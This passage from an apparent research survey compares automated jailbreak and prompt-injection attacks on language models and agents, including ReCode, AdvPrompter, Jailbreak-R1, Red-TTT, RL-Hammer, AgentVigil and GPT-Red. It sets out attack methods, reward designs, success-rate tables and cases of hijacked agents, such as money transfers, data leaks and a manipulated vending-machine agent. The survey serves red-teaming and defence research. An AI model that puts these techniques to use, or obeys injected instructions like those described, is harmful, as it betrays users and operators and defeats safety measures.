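The paper proposes an attack called ReCode. An untrained Qwen2.5-7B rewrites the request once in milder language, then a program randomly alters some characters and inserts the result into a hand-written, code-style template. Putting the original request into five such templates, with no rewriting, succeeded on an average of 7% of requests to the three commercial models. The full attack averaged 46% with the same number of calls. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, removing the template raised the success rate from 46% to 57%. The provider's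 filter blocked 40% of calls with the template and 15% without it.

On Gemini 3.1 Pro, a learned attacker would need to beat 11% if CodeAttack were the only baseline, but 80% if ReCode were. Neither baseline requires training. However, ReCode's designers could adjust it to these targets, while they used the older attacks mostly as published, so its lead over ReNeLLM and TAP may partly reflect that extra work.

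### Fitting a template to each target

Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, adapted their attack to each model but not to each request. They wrote a template as a list of rules for the target to follow, and improved it one rule at a time on GPT-3.5 Turbo. For most other models, they added a random search:

1. The program appends a suffix of 25 tokens to the template.
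2. It changes a few neighbouring tokens at a random position.
3. It keeps the change if the target becomes more likely to begin its answer with an agreeable word.
4. It repeats this up to 10,000 times, with up to ten restarts.

For the hardest models, the search began from a suffix that had worked on an easier request. Claude models don't provide the probabilities that the search needs, so attacks on them mostly used an option that let the user write the start of the model's answer.

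With GPT-4 as the judge, these attacks succeeded on all 50 test requests for every leading model tested, including Llama 2 Chat in three sizes, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The template alone was enough for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model used to tune it. When the responses were checked by hand, only Claude 2.1's included many false successes.

On the same requests and targets, a learned attacker could improve on these results only by using fewer queries or less human effort. The random search can make up to 100,000 queries for one request, although a single restart was usually enough. Experts also chose the method separately for each family of models. "Simple" here describes the algorithm and doesn't mean that the attack took little effort to develop.

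### When a trained attacker does worse than no attack

Chu and colleagues compared this template-and-search attack with 16 others, including two that fine-tune an attacker model, on the 160 requests that Chouldechova and colleagues later resampled. Template plus random search had the highest average success rate, 87% over nine models. MasterKey, a fine-tuned attacker that starts from human-written jailbreaks, averaged 56%, below the 62% for AIM, a single fixed template.

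AdvPrompter, a model trained to write suffixes, averaged 34% on the five open models where Chu and colleagues could run it. Unmodified requests averaged 40% on those models, and template plus random search averaged 85%.

That ranking depends heavily on which requests the benchmark contains. Llama 3.1 answered many of them without any attack, including requests for adult content or help with political campaigns. Adding a suffix to a request that already works can only lower the success rate. The table therefore shows separately the eight of 16 categories in which Llama 3.1 complied with at most 10% of unmodified requests. These include malicious software, terrorism and physical harm. The averages are calculated from the published rates for each category.

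| Attack on Llama 3.1 | All 16 categories | Eight most refused categories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unmodified request | 39% | 4% |
| AIM | 0% | 0% |
| MasterKey | 5% | 0% |
| AdvPrompter | 17% | 20% |
| TAP | 43% | 24% |
| Template plus random search | 55% | 24% |
| PAIR | 41% | 26% |

AdvPrompter is much better than no attack on the requests that Llama 3.1 normally refuses. Its deficit against template plus random search shrinks from 38 points to about 4, and one category, bypassing safety filters, accounts for more than half of that attack's remaining successes. Each category has only ten requests, so the order of the last four attacks isn't reliable, but the reversal between AdvPrompter and the unmodified request is large enough to take seriously.

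### AdvPrompter and untrained suffix writers

*Jailbreaks as Inference-Time Alignment* (Beetham, Chakraborty et al., 2026) tested whether AdvPrompter's training was necessary. Its attack, LIAR, has an ordinary language model continue the harmful request for up to 30 tokens, then sends the request and continuation to the target. It repeats this with new random continuations until one works. The language model is usually GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters. AdvPrompter also generates suffixes, but it starts from Llama 2 and needs 22 hours of training.

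They also tried several other untrained writers, including the base version of Llama 2 7B, which is nearly a frozen control for AdvPrompter. These are the success rates on 104 AdvBench requests with Vicuna 7B as the target.

| Suffix writer | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (request repeated) | 2.8% | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-2 | 12.6% | 53.1% | 97.1% |
| Llama 2 7B, base | 11.6% | 54.8% | 97.0% |
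| Llama 2 7B Chat | 32.9% | 40.3% | 41.3% |
| AdvPrompter | 26.9% | 84.6% | 98.1% |

AdvPrompter beat base Llama 2 by 15 points with one attempt, 30 points with ten and 1 point with 100. Llama 2 Chat beat AdvPrompter with one attempt, even though it had not been trained to attack, but it gained very little from 99 more. Beetham and colleagues found that larger models tend to write less varied suffixes, which would explain the small gain.

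On Llama 2 7B Chat, a harder target, training mattered at every budget tested. With 100 attempts, AdvPrompter reached a success rate of 28.9% and GPT-2 reached 3.9%. With 1,000 attempts, GPT-2 still reached only 9.3%, slightly above the 7.7% that AdvPrompter reached with ten.

Beetham and colleagues also prove that sampling from an untrained writer approaches the best possible attacker as the number of samples N grows. If ρ₀ is the untrained writer and ρ* the best attacker, the gap is at most

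$$\frac{1}{N-1}\,\text{KL}(\rho^*,\rho_0)$$

The KL divergence measures how far the best attacker's choice of suffixes is from the untrained writer's. The proof doesn't show that training is unnecessary, because it measures the gap by how a suffix ranks among the untrained writer's own suffixes, not by whether the suffix works. The best of 100 samples will usually rank near the top, but if only one suffix in 100,000 breaks the target, the best of 100 will still almost always fail, as happened on Llama 2.

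The near-tie on Vicuna is also less certain than it looks. To save computation, Beetham and colleagues limited answers to about 30 tokens, and they counted an answer as a success if it contained no refusal phrase. This method also accepts answers to a different question. In a separate run with 150-token answers, the length used in the AdvPrompter paper, GPT-2's success rate at 100 attempts was 87.5%. If AdvPrompter's figures come from that paper's 150-token answers, its real lead over GPT-2 at 100 attempts may be about ten points.

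AdvPrompter also did better than GPT-2 on three of four newer targets, although its training used only Vicuna. With 100 attempts on GPT-4.1, it reached 61.5%, against GPT-2's 36.5%. It led by only 3 points on GPT-4.1-mini, and GPT-2 led by 2 points on Llama 3.3 70B.

The same paper includes a small test of whether feedback helps without training. With 90 independent attempts per request, PAIR's attacker model broke GPT-3.5 on 92.7% of requests. With the same total split into three rounds of 30, and each attempt revised between rounds using the target's answers, it reached 98.8%. Most of PAIR's success in this setting came from repeated sampling, and reading the target's answers added about 6 percentage points.

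### Jailbreak-R1 with 120 attempts

Hu and colleagues provide the closest comparison between reinforcement learning, prompting and hand design. They tested three attackers built on the same model, Qwen2.5-7B, each with 120 attempts at the 200 HarmBench requests. The simplest attacker is the original model prompted to write a jailbreak. Jailbreak-R1 is the same model after reinforcement learning. In the ReNeLLM attack, the original model rewrites requests for use in hand-written scenarios.

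They ran each attacker with its weights frozen, and again with Red-TTT, their method for updating the weights during the attack.

| Attacker | Llama 3 8B | gpt-oss-20b | GPT-4.1-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompted model, frozen | 49.0% | 27.5% | 49.0% | 27.0% |
| Jailbreak-R1, frozen | 64.5% | 47.0% | 75.5% | 58.5% |
| ReNeLLM, frozen | 77.0% | 54.0% | 86.0% | 56.0% |
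| Prompted model, updated | 66.0% | 47.5% | 71.5% | 44.0% |
| Jailbreak-R1, updated | 77.0% | 70.0% | 92.5% | 76.5% |
| ReNeLLM, updated | 86.0% | 72.0% | 95.0% | 70.5% |

With frozen weights, Jailbreak-R1 beat the prompted model on all four targets, by 15.5 to 31.5 points. Its advantage persisted with repeated attempts, whereas AdvPrompter's disappeared on Vicuna. With a single attempt, Jailbreak-R1 averaged 10.1% and the prompted model 5.5%, though the prompted model was slightly ahead on Llama 3 8B.

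This comparison doesn't isolate what Jailbreak-R1 learned, because the two attackers had different instructions. Jailbreak-R1 plans a strategy before it writes the attack, and the experimenters supply the first words of its reply, which commit it to the task. The prompted model gets no such help, and in the two cases that Hu and colleagues describe in detail, it began by refusing to write an attack. Jailbreak-R1's lead may therefore come partly from refusing less often, which may itself be partly due to the supplied opening. Running the untrained Qwen model with Jailbreak-R1's exact instructions and opening would show how much the training added.

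Without training, ReNeLLM beat Jailbreak-R1 by 7 to 12.5 points on three of the four targets. Jailbreak-R1 led by 2.5 points on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but that is five requests out of 200, which is too few to establish a difference.

### Updating the weights during the attack

Red-TTT trains separately on each request and target. It divides the 120 attempts into 15 rounds of eight. After each round, it scores the attempts and adjusts a small set of extra weights attached to the attacker model, then uses the adjusted model to write the next eight. It discards the extra weights before the next request, so, like AutoInject, it doesn't test whether the learning carries over to new goals.

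The reward for an attack is

$$r = \rho\,d + 2p + 0.3\,e$$

Here p is the probability that the HarmBench classifier assigns to success, and d is a StrongREJECT-style score for how specific and convincing the answer is. The factor ρ reduces that score if the attack shares few words with the original request. The last term, e, adds a little for longer answers that aren't refusals. Rewarding partial progress lets the attacker learn from a round in which every attempt fails.

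Red-TTT also changes how rewards affect the weights. GRPO pushes the attacker towards every attempt that scores above the group's average, but a search needs only one success. Red-TTT instead computes the advantage of attempt i in a group of n as

$$A_i = \frac{e^{\beta_k r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\beta_k r_j}} - \frac{1}{n}$$

and raises β_k from 1/3 in the first round to 5 in the last. Suppose eight attempts earn rewards of 2, 1 and six zeros. In the first round, the advantages are about +0.08, +0.02 and −0.02, so the update favours both of the better attempts. In the last round, they are +0.87, −0.12 and −0.12, so it favours only the best one. The method also keeps the best attempts from earlier rounds and trains on up to two of them again.

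The overall rise from 55.9% to 72.4% is an average over the three attackers and four targets. The gain ranged from 9 to 23 points across the 12 combinations. Each updated attacker broke between 23% and 69% of the requests that its frozen control failed to break in 120 attempts.

The budgets aren't quite equal if every target call counts. Hu and colleagues also use the target model to produce the StrongREJECT score, which roughly doubles the calls to about 240 per request. The extra calls are unlikely to explain the gain on Llama 3 8B, where the frozen prompted model needed about 17 times as many attempts (roughly 2,000) to match the updated one. They didn't run this comparison on the other targets.

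The gain seems sensitive to the method's settings. For the prompted model on Llama 3 8B, the full method reached 66% and the frozen control 49%. Replacing the new advantage formula with GRPO's reduced the result to 50%. Training without replaying earlier attempts gave 46%, and so did using three rounds of 40 attempts. With any of these changes, updating the weights would have seemed useless. If Hu and colleagues chose the settings on these same requests, the 17-point gain on this pair is probably somewhat inflated. But the same settings also produced gains on three other targets and with two other attackers, which is hard to explain by tuning alone.

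### Rescoring Red-TTT with an independent judge

The largest term in Red-TTT's reward comes from the HarmBench classifier, which also decides the final score together with a search for refusal phrases. Removing the classifier from the reward reduced the success rate on Llama 3 8B to 46%, below the frozen control. The drop may only mean that the classifier gives the most useful signal, but it would also occur if the attacker were learning to exploit the classifier.

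To test for this, Hu and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash rescore the answers for the prompted model, once with the HarmBench classifier's instructions and once with a stricter definition that requires useful content. Each cell gives the success rate with frozen weights, then the rate with updates.

| Target | HarmBench classifier | Gemini, same instructions | Gemini, stricter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
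| Llama 3 8B | 49.0% → 66.0% | 37.5% → 45.5% | 25.5% → 31.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27.5% → 47.5% | 3.5% → 7.5% | 2.5% → 6.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 49.0% → 71.5% | 36.5% → 49.5% | 26.5% → 37.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 27.0% → 44.0% | 23.5% → 35.5% | 17.5% → 27.5% |

The updated attacker stayed ahead on every target, so judge exploitation doesn't explain the whole effect. But the average gain fell from about 19 points to about 9 with the same instructions and to 7.5 with the stricter ones.

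Much of the fall happened because Gemini accepted fewer answers than the classifier did for both attackers. For the frozen control, it accepted about two thirds as many. If the same ratio had held for the updated attacker, the gain would have been nearly 13 points instead of 9. The remaining difference of 3 or 4 points could be because the updated attacker learned to exploit the classifier's mistakes, or because its extra successes were on harder requests, where the target's answers may be more evasive.

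On gpt-oss-20b, Gemini rejected most of both attackers' successes, leaving 15 broken requests for the attacker with updates and 7 for the one without. This is weak evidence that updates help on this target. The rescoring is also biased against both attackers because it covers only one answer per request. If Gemini had been the judge from the start, an attacker might have found a different answer that Gemini accepted.

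Hu and colleagues rescored only the prompted model's answers, so the comparison between Jailbreak-R1 and ReNeLLM still depends only on the HarmBench classifier and the phrase search.

### Training compared with hand design

Success rates from different studies can't be combined to rank these attacks. *Fair ASR* and Hu and colleagues both ran ReNeLLM against gpt-oss-20b, with the same attacker model and HarmBench requests. *Fair ASR* measured 99.5% with 100 calls, and Hu and colleagues measured 54.0% with 120. The studies used different judges and possibly different versions of the attack. The 45.5-point gap between their results is larger than any gain from training in Hu and colleagues' table, so only comparisons within a study are informative.

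Within studies, trained attackers usually beat similar untrained ones, especially on targets that are hard to break. AdvPrompter was far ahead of GPT-2 on Llama 2, Jailbreak-R1 beat the prompted Qwen model everywhere, and Red-TTT's updates helped every attacker. In Feng and colleagues' study, Jailbreak-R1 also needed far fewer attempts than random text changes. On easy targets such as Vicuna, an untrained model given 100 attempts did nearly as well as a trained one.

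Trained attackers do worse when compared with attacks that include good human ideas. Frozen ReNeLLM, which uses three well-chosen scenarios and a set of rewriting rules, beat a model prompted with a plain instruction, even after Red-TTT had updated that model's weights. It won on all four targets, by 6.5 to 14.5 points.

Hand design and training also work together. Updating the weights of the ReNeLLM attacker gave the highest success rate on three of the four targets, and updating Jailbreak-R1 gave the highest on the fourth, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. To measure what training adds to the best available attack, researchers should therefore start both the learned attacker and its frozen control from the best hand-designed procedure. Hu and colleagues did this with ReNeLLM and found gains of 9 to 18 points, but they did not use an independent judge.

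## Results on prompt injection against agents

An injection that tells an agent to transfer $500 fails if the agent sends the money to the wrong account, asks the user to confirm, or promises to make the transfer and then doesn't. Guessing therefore rarely works, and Chen and colleagues note that randomly sampled suffixes almost never trigger the required action. The check also records only success or failure, so a failed attempt doesn't show how close it came.

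This is a serious problem for training with GRPO, because the attacker learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. If it writes a group of eight texts for each goal, and each text has a 25% chance of success, about 90% of the groups contain both successes and failures. If the chance is 0.1%, fewer than 1% do.

### TAP and GCG on 80 task pairs

Hofer and colleagues adapted two jailbreak attacks, GCG and TAP, to AgentDojo. Both are search attacks, so the experiment shows how well search can work without learning. They picked five user tasks and four attacker goals from each of AgentDojo's four settings, for a total of 80 pairs.

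Hofer and colleagues' version of GCG puts 15 adjustable tokens before the goal and 15 after it. It changes these tokens over 800 steps, testing 256 candidates at each step, to make the agent more likely to announce that it will carry out the goal. In a smaller test, aiming for the announcement succeeded about 13% of the time, compared with about 5% when aiming for the tool call itself. In TAP, GPT-5 writes the injections, reads the agent's reply and tool calls, and tries again. GPT-5-mini scores each attempt from 1 to 10 and gives credit for partial progress. With the settings Hofer and colleagues used, one TAP search can test only about 100 candidates, compared with about 205,000 for GCG.

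Both attacks also have a universal version, which in effect searches for a template, with one prefix and one suffix that work when placed around any goal. These are the average success rates over all runs. The plain-request figure is an estimate from the approximate rates in the four settings.

| Attack | Qwen3-4B | GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain request | about 11% | not stated |
| GCG, one pair at a time | 23.0% | under 1% (tuned on open models) |
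| GCG, universal | 24.1% | under 1% (tuned on open models) |
| TAP with GPT-5-mini, one pair at a time | 36.6% | 2.8% |
| TAP with GPT-5-mini, universal | 10.7% | 0.4% |
| TAP with GPT-5, one pair at a time | 44.6% | 4.5% |
| TAP with GPT-5, universal | 45.2% | 4.7% |

TAP with GPT-5 succeeded about four times as often as the plain request on Qwen3-4B. The plain request worked about 25% of the time in the Slack workspace and 20% in the bank, but almost never in the office suite or the travel agency. Hofer and colleagues didn't test AgentDojo's stronger templates, such as Important Instructions. This omission matters because TAP often broke Qwen3-4B with its first or second text, usually a generic claim of authority. A good template might have come close to TAP's result on this target without any search.

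GCG's gradients didn't seem to help. When Hofer and colleagues replaced the gradient-guided choice of tokens with a random one, the success rate on Qwen3-4B in the office and Slack settings was about 33%, compared with about 25% for ordinary GCG. GCG was also slower than TAP. A search on one pair took about 1.5 hours on a single processor, compared with 0.6 hours for TAP, and a universal search took 22 hours, compared with 2.4.

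### What "30% within four" counts

GPT-5 was much harder to break than Qwen3-4B. Many texts that worked on Qwen3-4B tried to override the user's task, but GPT-5 mostly ignored such texts. The texts that worked on GPT-5 looked like ordinary document contents or presented the attacker's goal as a step that the user's task required. GPT-5 also tended to ask clarifying questions before acting, which stopped attacks that depended on the agent working alone.

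Hofer and colleagues repeated each search four times and ran each resulting text six times. The table therefore shows one-shot rates for texts that a search had already selected. These are the rates that matter to an attacker who plants a text once.

They also report the share of pairs broken by at least one of the four searches. On GPT-5, the share was 30% for universal TAP and about 14% for TAP aimed at one pair at a time. The 30% can't come from running each text once, because at an average success rate of 4.7% per run, four runs can break at most 4 × 4.7% = 18.8% of the pairs. The 30% probably includes every pair broken in any of the 24 runs, so an attacker with only four chances against GPT-5 should expect a lower rate.

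The two versions of TAP had almost the same average on GPT-5 but very different totals. The version that targeted one pair at a time succeeded on fewer pairs than the version that used universal texts, but did so more reliably. Reporting only the average would have hidden this difference.

### The model behind TAP

Replacing GPT-5-mini with GPT-5 as the attacker model raised TAP's success rate on Qwen3-4B by 8 points when TAP worked on one pair at a time, and by more than 34 points for universal TAP. With GPT-5-mini, universal TAP did no better than the plain request and less than half as well as universal GCG. Anyone who tested only GPT-5-mini would have concluded that GCG was the better way to find a reusable attack.

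Some of GPT-5's advantage may come from refusing less often. At first, about 47% of GPT-5-mini's outcomes were empty texts or refusals. It sometimes returned a properly formatted injection that warned the target not to trust it. Hofer and colleagues changed the instructions and the scoring, which cut these failures to about 23%, and GPT-5 refused even less often.

TAP's results might also be too low, because its judge, GPT-5-mini, approved too many texts that didn't work. The published precision (52.3%) and accuracy (53.1%) imply that it approved about 98% of the texts scored on Qwen3-4B, but only about half of those worked. TAP stops searching once the judge approves a text, so it must often have stopped with one that failed. AgentDojo's programs decided the final result, so the judge's errors couldn't inflate the reported rates.

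*Automated Prompt Injection Attacks Against LLM Agents* (Hofer, 2025), an earlier account of the same project, gives slightly different figures for GCG but the same 45.2% for TAP. It also reports that TAP succeeded at least once on up to 72.5% of the pairs on Qwen3-4B.

### Attacks tuned on small models

An attacker who can't make many queries to GPT-5 might prepare on an open model. To test this approach, Hofer and colleagues took GCG texts that had worked on Qwen3-4B and tried them on seven other models, using 20 pairs. The universal texts succeeded 47.5% of the time on Qwen3-4B, 36.0% on Qwen3-32B and 29.6% on Qwen3-235B. They succeeded 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

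These rates are generous because the test included only pairs on which the attack had worked against the original model. The result applies only to token strings tuned on one small model. Hofer and colleagues didn't run the same transfer test on TAP's readable texts, which might transfer better.

### RL-Hammer and its frozen control

None of these attacks uses a trained attacker. Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) trained one in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*. Their method, RL-Hammer, trains Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to rewrite an attacker's goal as an injection. They used the InjecAgent benchmark, which is simpler than AgentDojo. Its agent has only two tools, the one the user needs and the one the attacker wants it to use. They trained on 310 samples, validated on 100 and tested on another 100.

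Ordinary GRPO reached about 60% against Llama 3.1 8B but stayed near zero against a model trained to resist injections. Training the attacker on Llama first didn't solve the problem, because the attacker specialised in Llama and still got almost no reward against the resistant model. Midway through that training, however, it had occasionally written injections that worked on both models.

RL-Hammer therefore sends every text to both an easy target and a hard one in the same training run. Breaking both earns a reward of 1, breaking only the hard target earns α, and breaking only the easy one earns 1 − α, where α is between 0 and 1. Early in training, nearly all differences in reward come from the easy target. As the attacker improves, more of its texts happen to work on the hard target too, and those texts get a higher reward. Wen and colleagues also removed GRPO's penalty for drifting from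 the starting model, because even a small penalty led to weaker attacks.

These are the results on the 100 test samples. The template is InjecAgent's own "enhanced" version, and the untrained Llama is the frozen control.

| Target | Plain request | Template | Untrained Llama | RL-Hammer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31% | 46% | 25% | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign 8B (trained to resist injections) | 0% | 3% | 0% | 98% |
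| GPT-4o | 0% | 3% | 0% | 98% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 0% | 0% | 92% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1% | 5% | 1% | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2% | 1% | 3% | 83% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0% | 0% | 0% | 77% |

RL-Hammer trained separately for each target in the table, and for GPT-5 it also used GPT-5-mini as a practice target. GCG did much worse, with success rates of 32% on Llama, 21% on Meta-SecAlign 8B and 1% on GPT-4o. The paper's text reports a success rate of 80% or more for RL-Hammer on every target, but the published table has lower rates for GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet.

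These differences are too large to be due to chance, even with 100 samples. The frozen control also shows that not just any language model could have written these attacks. On Llama 3.1 8B, having the untrained model rewrite the request worked slightly worse than leaving it unchanged.

### What 99,200 attempts could have bought

Training RL-Hammer takes many queries. The attacker writes eight texts for each of 310 samples in each of 40 passes through the data, for a total of 99,200 texts, and each one goes to at least two targets. Wen and colleagues name the number of queries as their method's main limitation. Chen and colleagues report that AutoInject is competitive with RL-Hammer with fewer queries.

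The 99,200 calls to the hard target average 992 for each of the 100 test samples, far more than any baseline in the table had. The untrained Llama scored zero on GPT-4o, which is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of up to about 3% per attempt. Even if the true rate were only 0.1% on every sample, 992 attempts at each would break about 63% of them.

The true rate may be much lower. When Wen and colleagues trained the attacker directly on a hard target, the reward stayed near zero, so thousands of texts from a barely changed model hardly ever worked. But a curve that looks like zero on a plot could represent 0.1% or 0.001%, and repeated sampling would be useful in the first case and nearly useless in the second. The experiment shows that training greatly raised the success rate of a single attempt, but not that training was a better use of the queries than sampling from the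 untrained model.

Wen and colleagues found that the trained attacker tends to settle on one simple pattern, sometimes just a fixed opening and closing around an unchanged request. They point out that someone could then discard the attacker model and reuse the wrapper. *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a case that looks the same. Llama 3.1 8B ignored InjecAgent's original request to transfer money, but obeyed it when an attacker trained for 20 passes with RL-Hammer added some sentences after it.

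In such cases the learned attacker has converged on a template, so comparing it with hand-written templates means comparing two ways of finding a template. Universal TAP is a third way. TAP with a strong attacker model and as many queries as the learned attacker would have been a more demanding baseline than the templates in the table, which use no queries.

RL-Hammer did less well on AgentDojo, where the agent has all of its usual tools. It succeeded 51% of the time on GPT-4o and 26% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a template that mentions the tools by name reached 21% and 12%. Even when Wen and colleagues gave the attacker's request to the agents as if it came from the user, the agents completed only 63% and 40% of the goals. RL-Hammer's success rate on GPT-4o was therefore about four fifths of the rate for direct requests.

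The 21% baseline is lower than the 47.7% that Debenedetti and colleagues measured for their best template on GPT-4o. The difference may come from the version of GPT-4o rather than a weaker template. A later study of the August 2024 version measured 22% to 25% for AgentDojo's hand-written attack.

### AgentVigil's better templates

In *AGENTVIGIL*, Wang, Siu and colleagues (2025) claim that their search attack nearly doubles the success rate of hand-written attacks. AgentVigil starts from a collection of templates, has GPT-4o-mini shorten, expand, rephrase or combine them, and tests the results on the target. It scores each template by the share of tasks on which it succeeds, plus a bonus for any task on which no earlier template had succeeded. The bonus gives the search more information than the success rate alone. AgentVigil then chooses which template to modify next by balancing high-scoring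 templates against ones it has rarely tried.

Wang and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo and on VWA-adv, a benchmark for agents that use websites.

| Target | Benchmark's hand-written attack | AgentVigil's starting templates | After the search |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3-mini on AgentDojo | 38% | 63% | 71% |
| GPT-4o on VWA-adv | 36% | 54% | 70% |

On AgentDojo, 25 of the 33 points came from the starting templates, which Wang and colleagues collected from earlier research, online sources and their own ideas. The search added the other 8. On the web tasks, the search added 16 of the 34 points. The near-doubling is therefore mostly evidence that the benchmark's hand-written attack was weak, especially on AgentDojo. When Wang and colleagues started the search from AgentDojo's own templates, it stopped improving after about four rounds.

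AgentVigil and the hand-written attacks probably also got different numbers of attempts. The transfer tests count a task as broken if any of AgentVigil's five best texts works, but Wang and colleagues don't state how many hand-written texts they combined in the same way. The 70% on the web tasks seems to include every text from the search, because the five best reached only 60% on the same tasks.

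AgentVigil's lead also depends on the target. With a newer version of o3-mini, the hand-written attack reached about 50% and AgentVigil about 74%. Wang and colleagues then tested the texts they had developed on o3-mini against other models. On new AgentDojo tasks, AgentVigil's five texts together reached 19% on GPT-4o and 4% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, below the hand-written attack's 25% and 8%. A template tuned to one model can therefore do worse on another model than an untuned template.

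### GPT-Red against people and GPT-5.5

RL-Hammer trained a small model that almost never succeeded against strong targets when its weights were frozen. *GPT-Red* tests whether training still helps when the attacker is a leading model that already attacks well without it. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train the attacker, also called GPT-Red, against several OpenAI models that were being trained at the same time to resist its attacks.

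The attacker works in a terminal with a tool for querying the target. It writes an attack to a file, runs the target on it, reads what the target did, and edits the file. It may see the target's full sequence of actions, the probabilities of the target's words, and comments from judges. Only the final attack counts. The attacker may change only content that an outsider could control, such as a single search result or an email.

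Before the main training run, OpenAI measured how much this feedback helps an attacker whose weights are not updated. The attacker, a model without safety restrictions, tried to make a target break its developer's instructions. It succeeded more often when it could read the results of its earlier queries than when it made the same number of independent attempts, and the advantage grew with the number of queries.

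OpenAI then compared attackers on scenarios from a public prompt-injection competition held in late 2025, with GPT-5.1 as the target. It removed each human-written attack and had a model write a new one in the same place. OpenAI's July 2026 announcement of *GPT-Red* reports that GPT-Red succeeded on 84% of scenarios and people on 13%. Untrained GPT-5.5 did about as well as people when it wrote a single attack without querying the target. It did much better when it could query the target, but not as well as GPT-Red.

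### Equal attempts and equal access

The 84% and 13% don't come from equal conditions. GPT-Red could test its drafts on GPT-5.1 before submitting one, and neither the paper nor the announcement says how many attempts people made or what feedback they received. The two documents also describe the measure differently, as the share of scenarios with a successful attack in the announcement and as an average attack success rate in the paper.

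If 13% is the average success rate of a single human attack, people could break a larger share of scenarios with several attacks. Ten independent attacks, each with a 13% chance of success, would break about 75% of scenarios. Human attacks on the same scenario probably tend to succeed or fail together, so the real figure would be lower.

Experience with the target may also have favoured GPT-Red. The competition's scenarios were new to it, but its training included a range of earlier OpenAI models up to GPT-5.5, possibly including GPT-5.1. The paper warns that the result doesn't mean GPT-Red is better than human red-teamers in general, since people may find new scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red misses.

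The comparison with GPT-5.5 is much better matched, because GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5's weights and both could use the query tool. GPT-Red chose to make more queries, which could explain part of its lead, but it also had a higher success rate at the same number of queries. This is good evidence that training improved how well the attacker used each query, though some of the improvement may have come from GPT-Red refusing less often than GPT-5.5 to write attacks.

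### Ten data-theft tasks

A second test is closer to a real security exercise. The target is OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, running on GPT-5.4 mini, and the attacker has to make it leak private data in ten scenarios. The attacker chooses the order of the scenarios and can apply what it learns in one to the next. OpenAI ran GPT-Red and untrained GPT-5.5 three times each with the same tools, and tracked the number of successes as the attacker used more tokens.

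GPT-5.5 did about as well as GPT-Red on the easier tasks but then stopped improving, while GPT-Red went on to break harder ones. Because the comparison covers the whole token budget, it shows what a single success rate could not: giving GPT-5.5 more tokens, within the range tested, would not have let it catch up. An evaluator who stopped after the easy tasks would have seen almost no benefit from training.

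Ten tasks and three runs are enough to show this pattern but not to measure its size precisely. The budget also counts the attacker's tokens rather than its calls to the target. If GPT-Red spends fewer tokens on planning and more on calls, its advantage would be different under a budget that counts calls, which matters more to an attacker whose main risk is getting caught.

OpenAI also tested GPT-Red on an AI agent that ran a vending machine in the company's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation and then attacked the real agent, which lowered a price, ordered an expensive item to sell for $0.50 and cancelled another customer's order. An attack prepared in simulation can therefore work on the real system. The test doesn't measure how much training helped, because no untrained model tried the same task.

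### When training pays

RL-Hammer's 72% on GPT-5 and TAP's 4.7% come from different benchmarks and budgets, so the gap between them doesn't measure the value of training.

In the RL-Hammer and GPT-Red experiments, training the attacker helped little on tasks that an untrained attacker could already do, such as the easy data-theft tasks, but helped a lot on tasks where the untrained attacker rarely or never succeeded. On weak targets such as Qwen3-4B, a capable prompted model often succeeds on its first or second try, so training can add less.

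Training is also hardest to start against strong targets. RL-Hammer needed an easier target to train on, and GPT-Red started from a model that could already break some scenarios. A researcher who trains a weak attacker directly against a strong target may find no benefit and wrongly conclude that the target is safe or that learning doesn't help.

Training RL-Hammer is easiest to justify when one training run covers many goals. For a single goal, a TAP search with about 100 candidates is the obvious first attack to try.

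A stronger attacker model can also raise the success rate without any training, as GPT-5 did in universal TAP. A tester may therefore have to choose between training a small attacker and prompting a large one. None of these studies compares the two using the same number of target calls, including the calls used for training.

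## Defended targets, unseen tasks and repeated attacks

RL-Hammer's lead over InjecAgent's template was 54 percentage points on Llama 3.1 8B and 95 on Meta-SecAlign 8B, the version trained to resist injections. The lead grew because the template's success rate fell from 46% to 3%, not because RL-Hammer did better.

Developers train models against attacks they know about, and published templates are among the easiest to collect. A template's low score on such a model may show only that the developers had seen something like it. The score is poor evidence about attacks they hadn't seen, whether a person or a trained model wrote them.

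### Fixed and adaptive attacks on 12 defences

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr and colleagues attacked 12 published defences of four kinds: extra instructions in the prompt, training on examples of attacks, separate models that screen for attacks, and checks meant to stay hidden from the attacker. For each defence, they used the methods they thought most likely to work, chosen from gradient search, reinforcement learning, evolutionary search and human red teaming. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The researchers checked the successes by hand.

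On AgentDojo, they compared the Important Instructions template with evolutionary search on 80 pairs of user task and goal. They used the original version of the search, which Chen and colleagues later rebuilt with a smaller model, and allowed it up to 800 queries per pair. The table shows some of the results, and its last column leaves out pairs on which the search never succeeded.

| Target | Template | Search | Median queries to first success |
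| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 35% | 100% | 14 |
| Meta-SecAlign 70B | 5% | 96% | 37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with PIGuard (screening model) | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with MELON (hidden check) | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting (prompt defence) | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |

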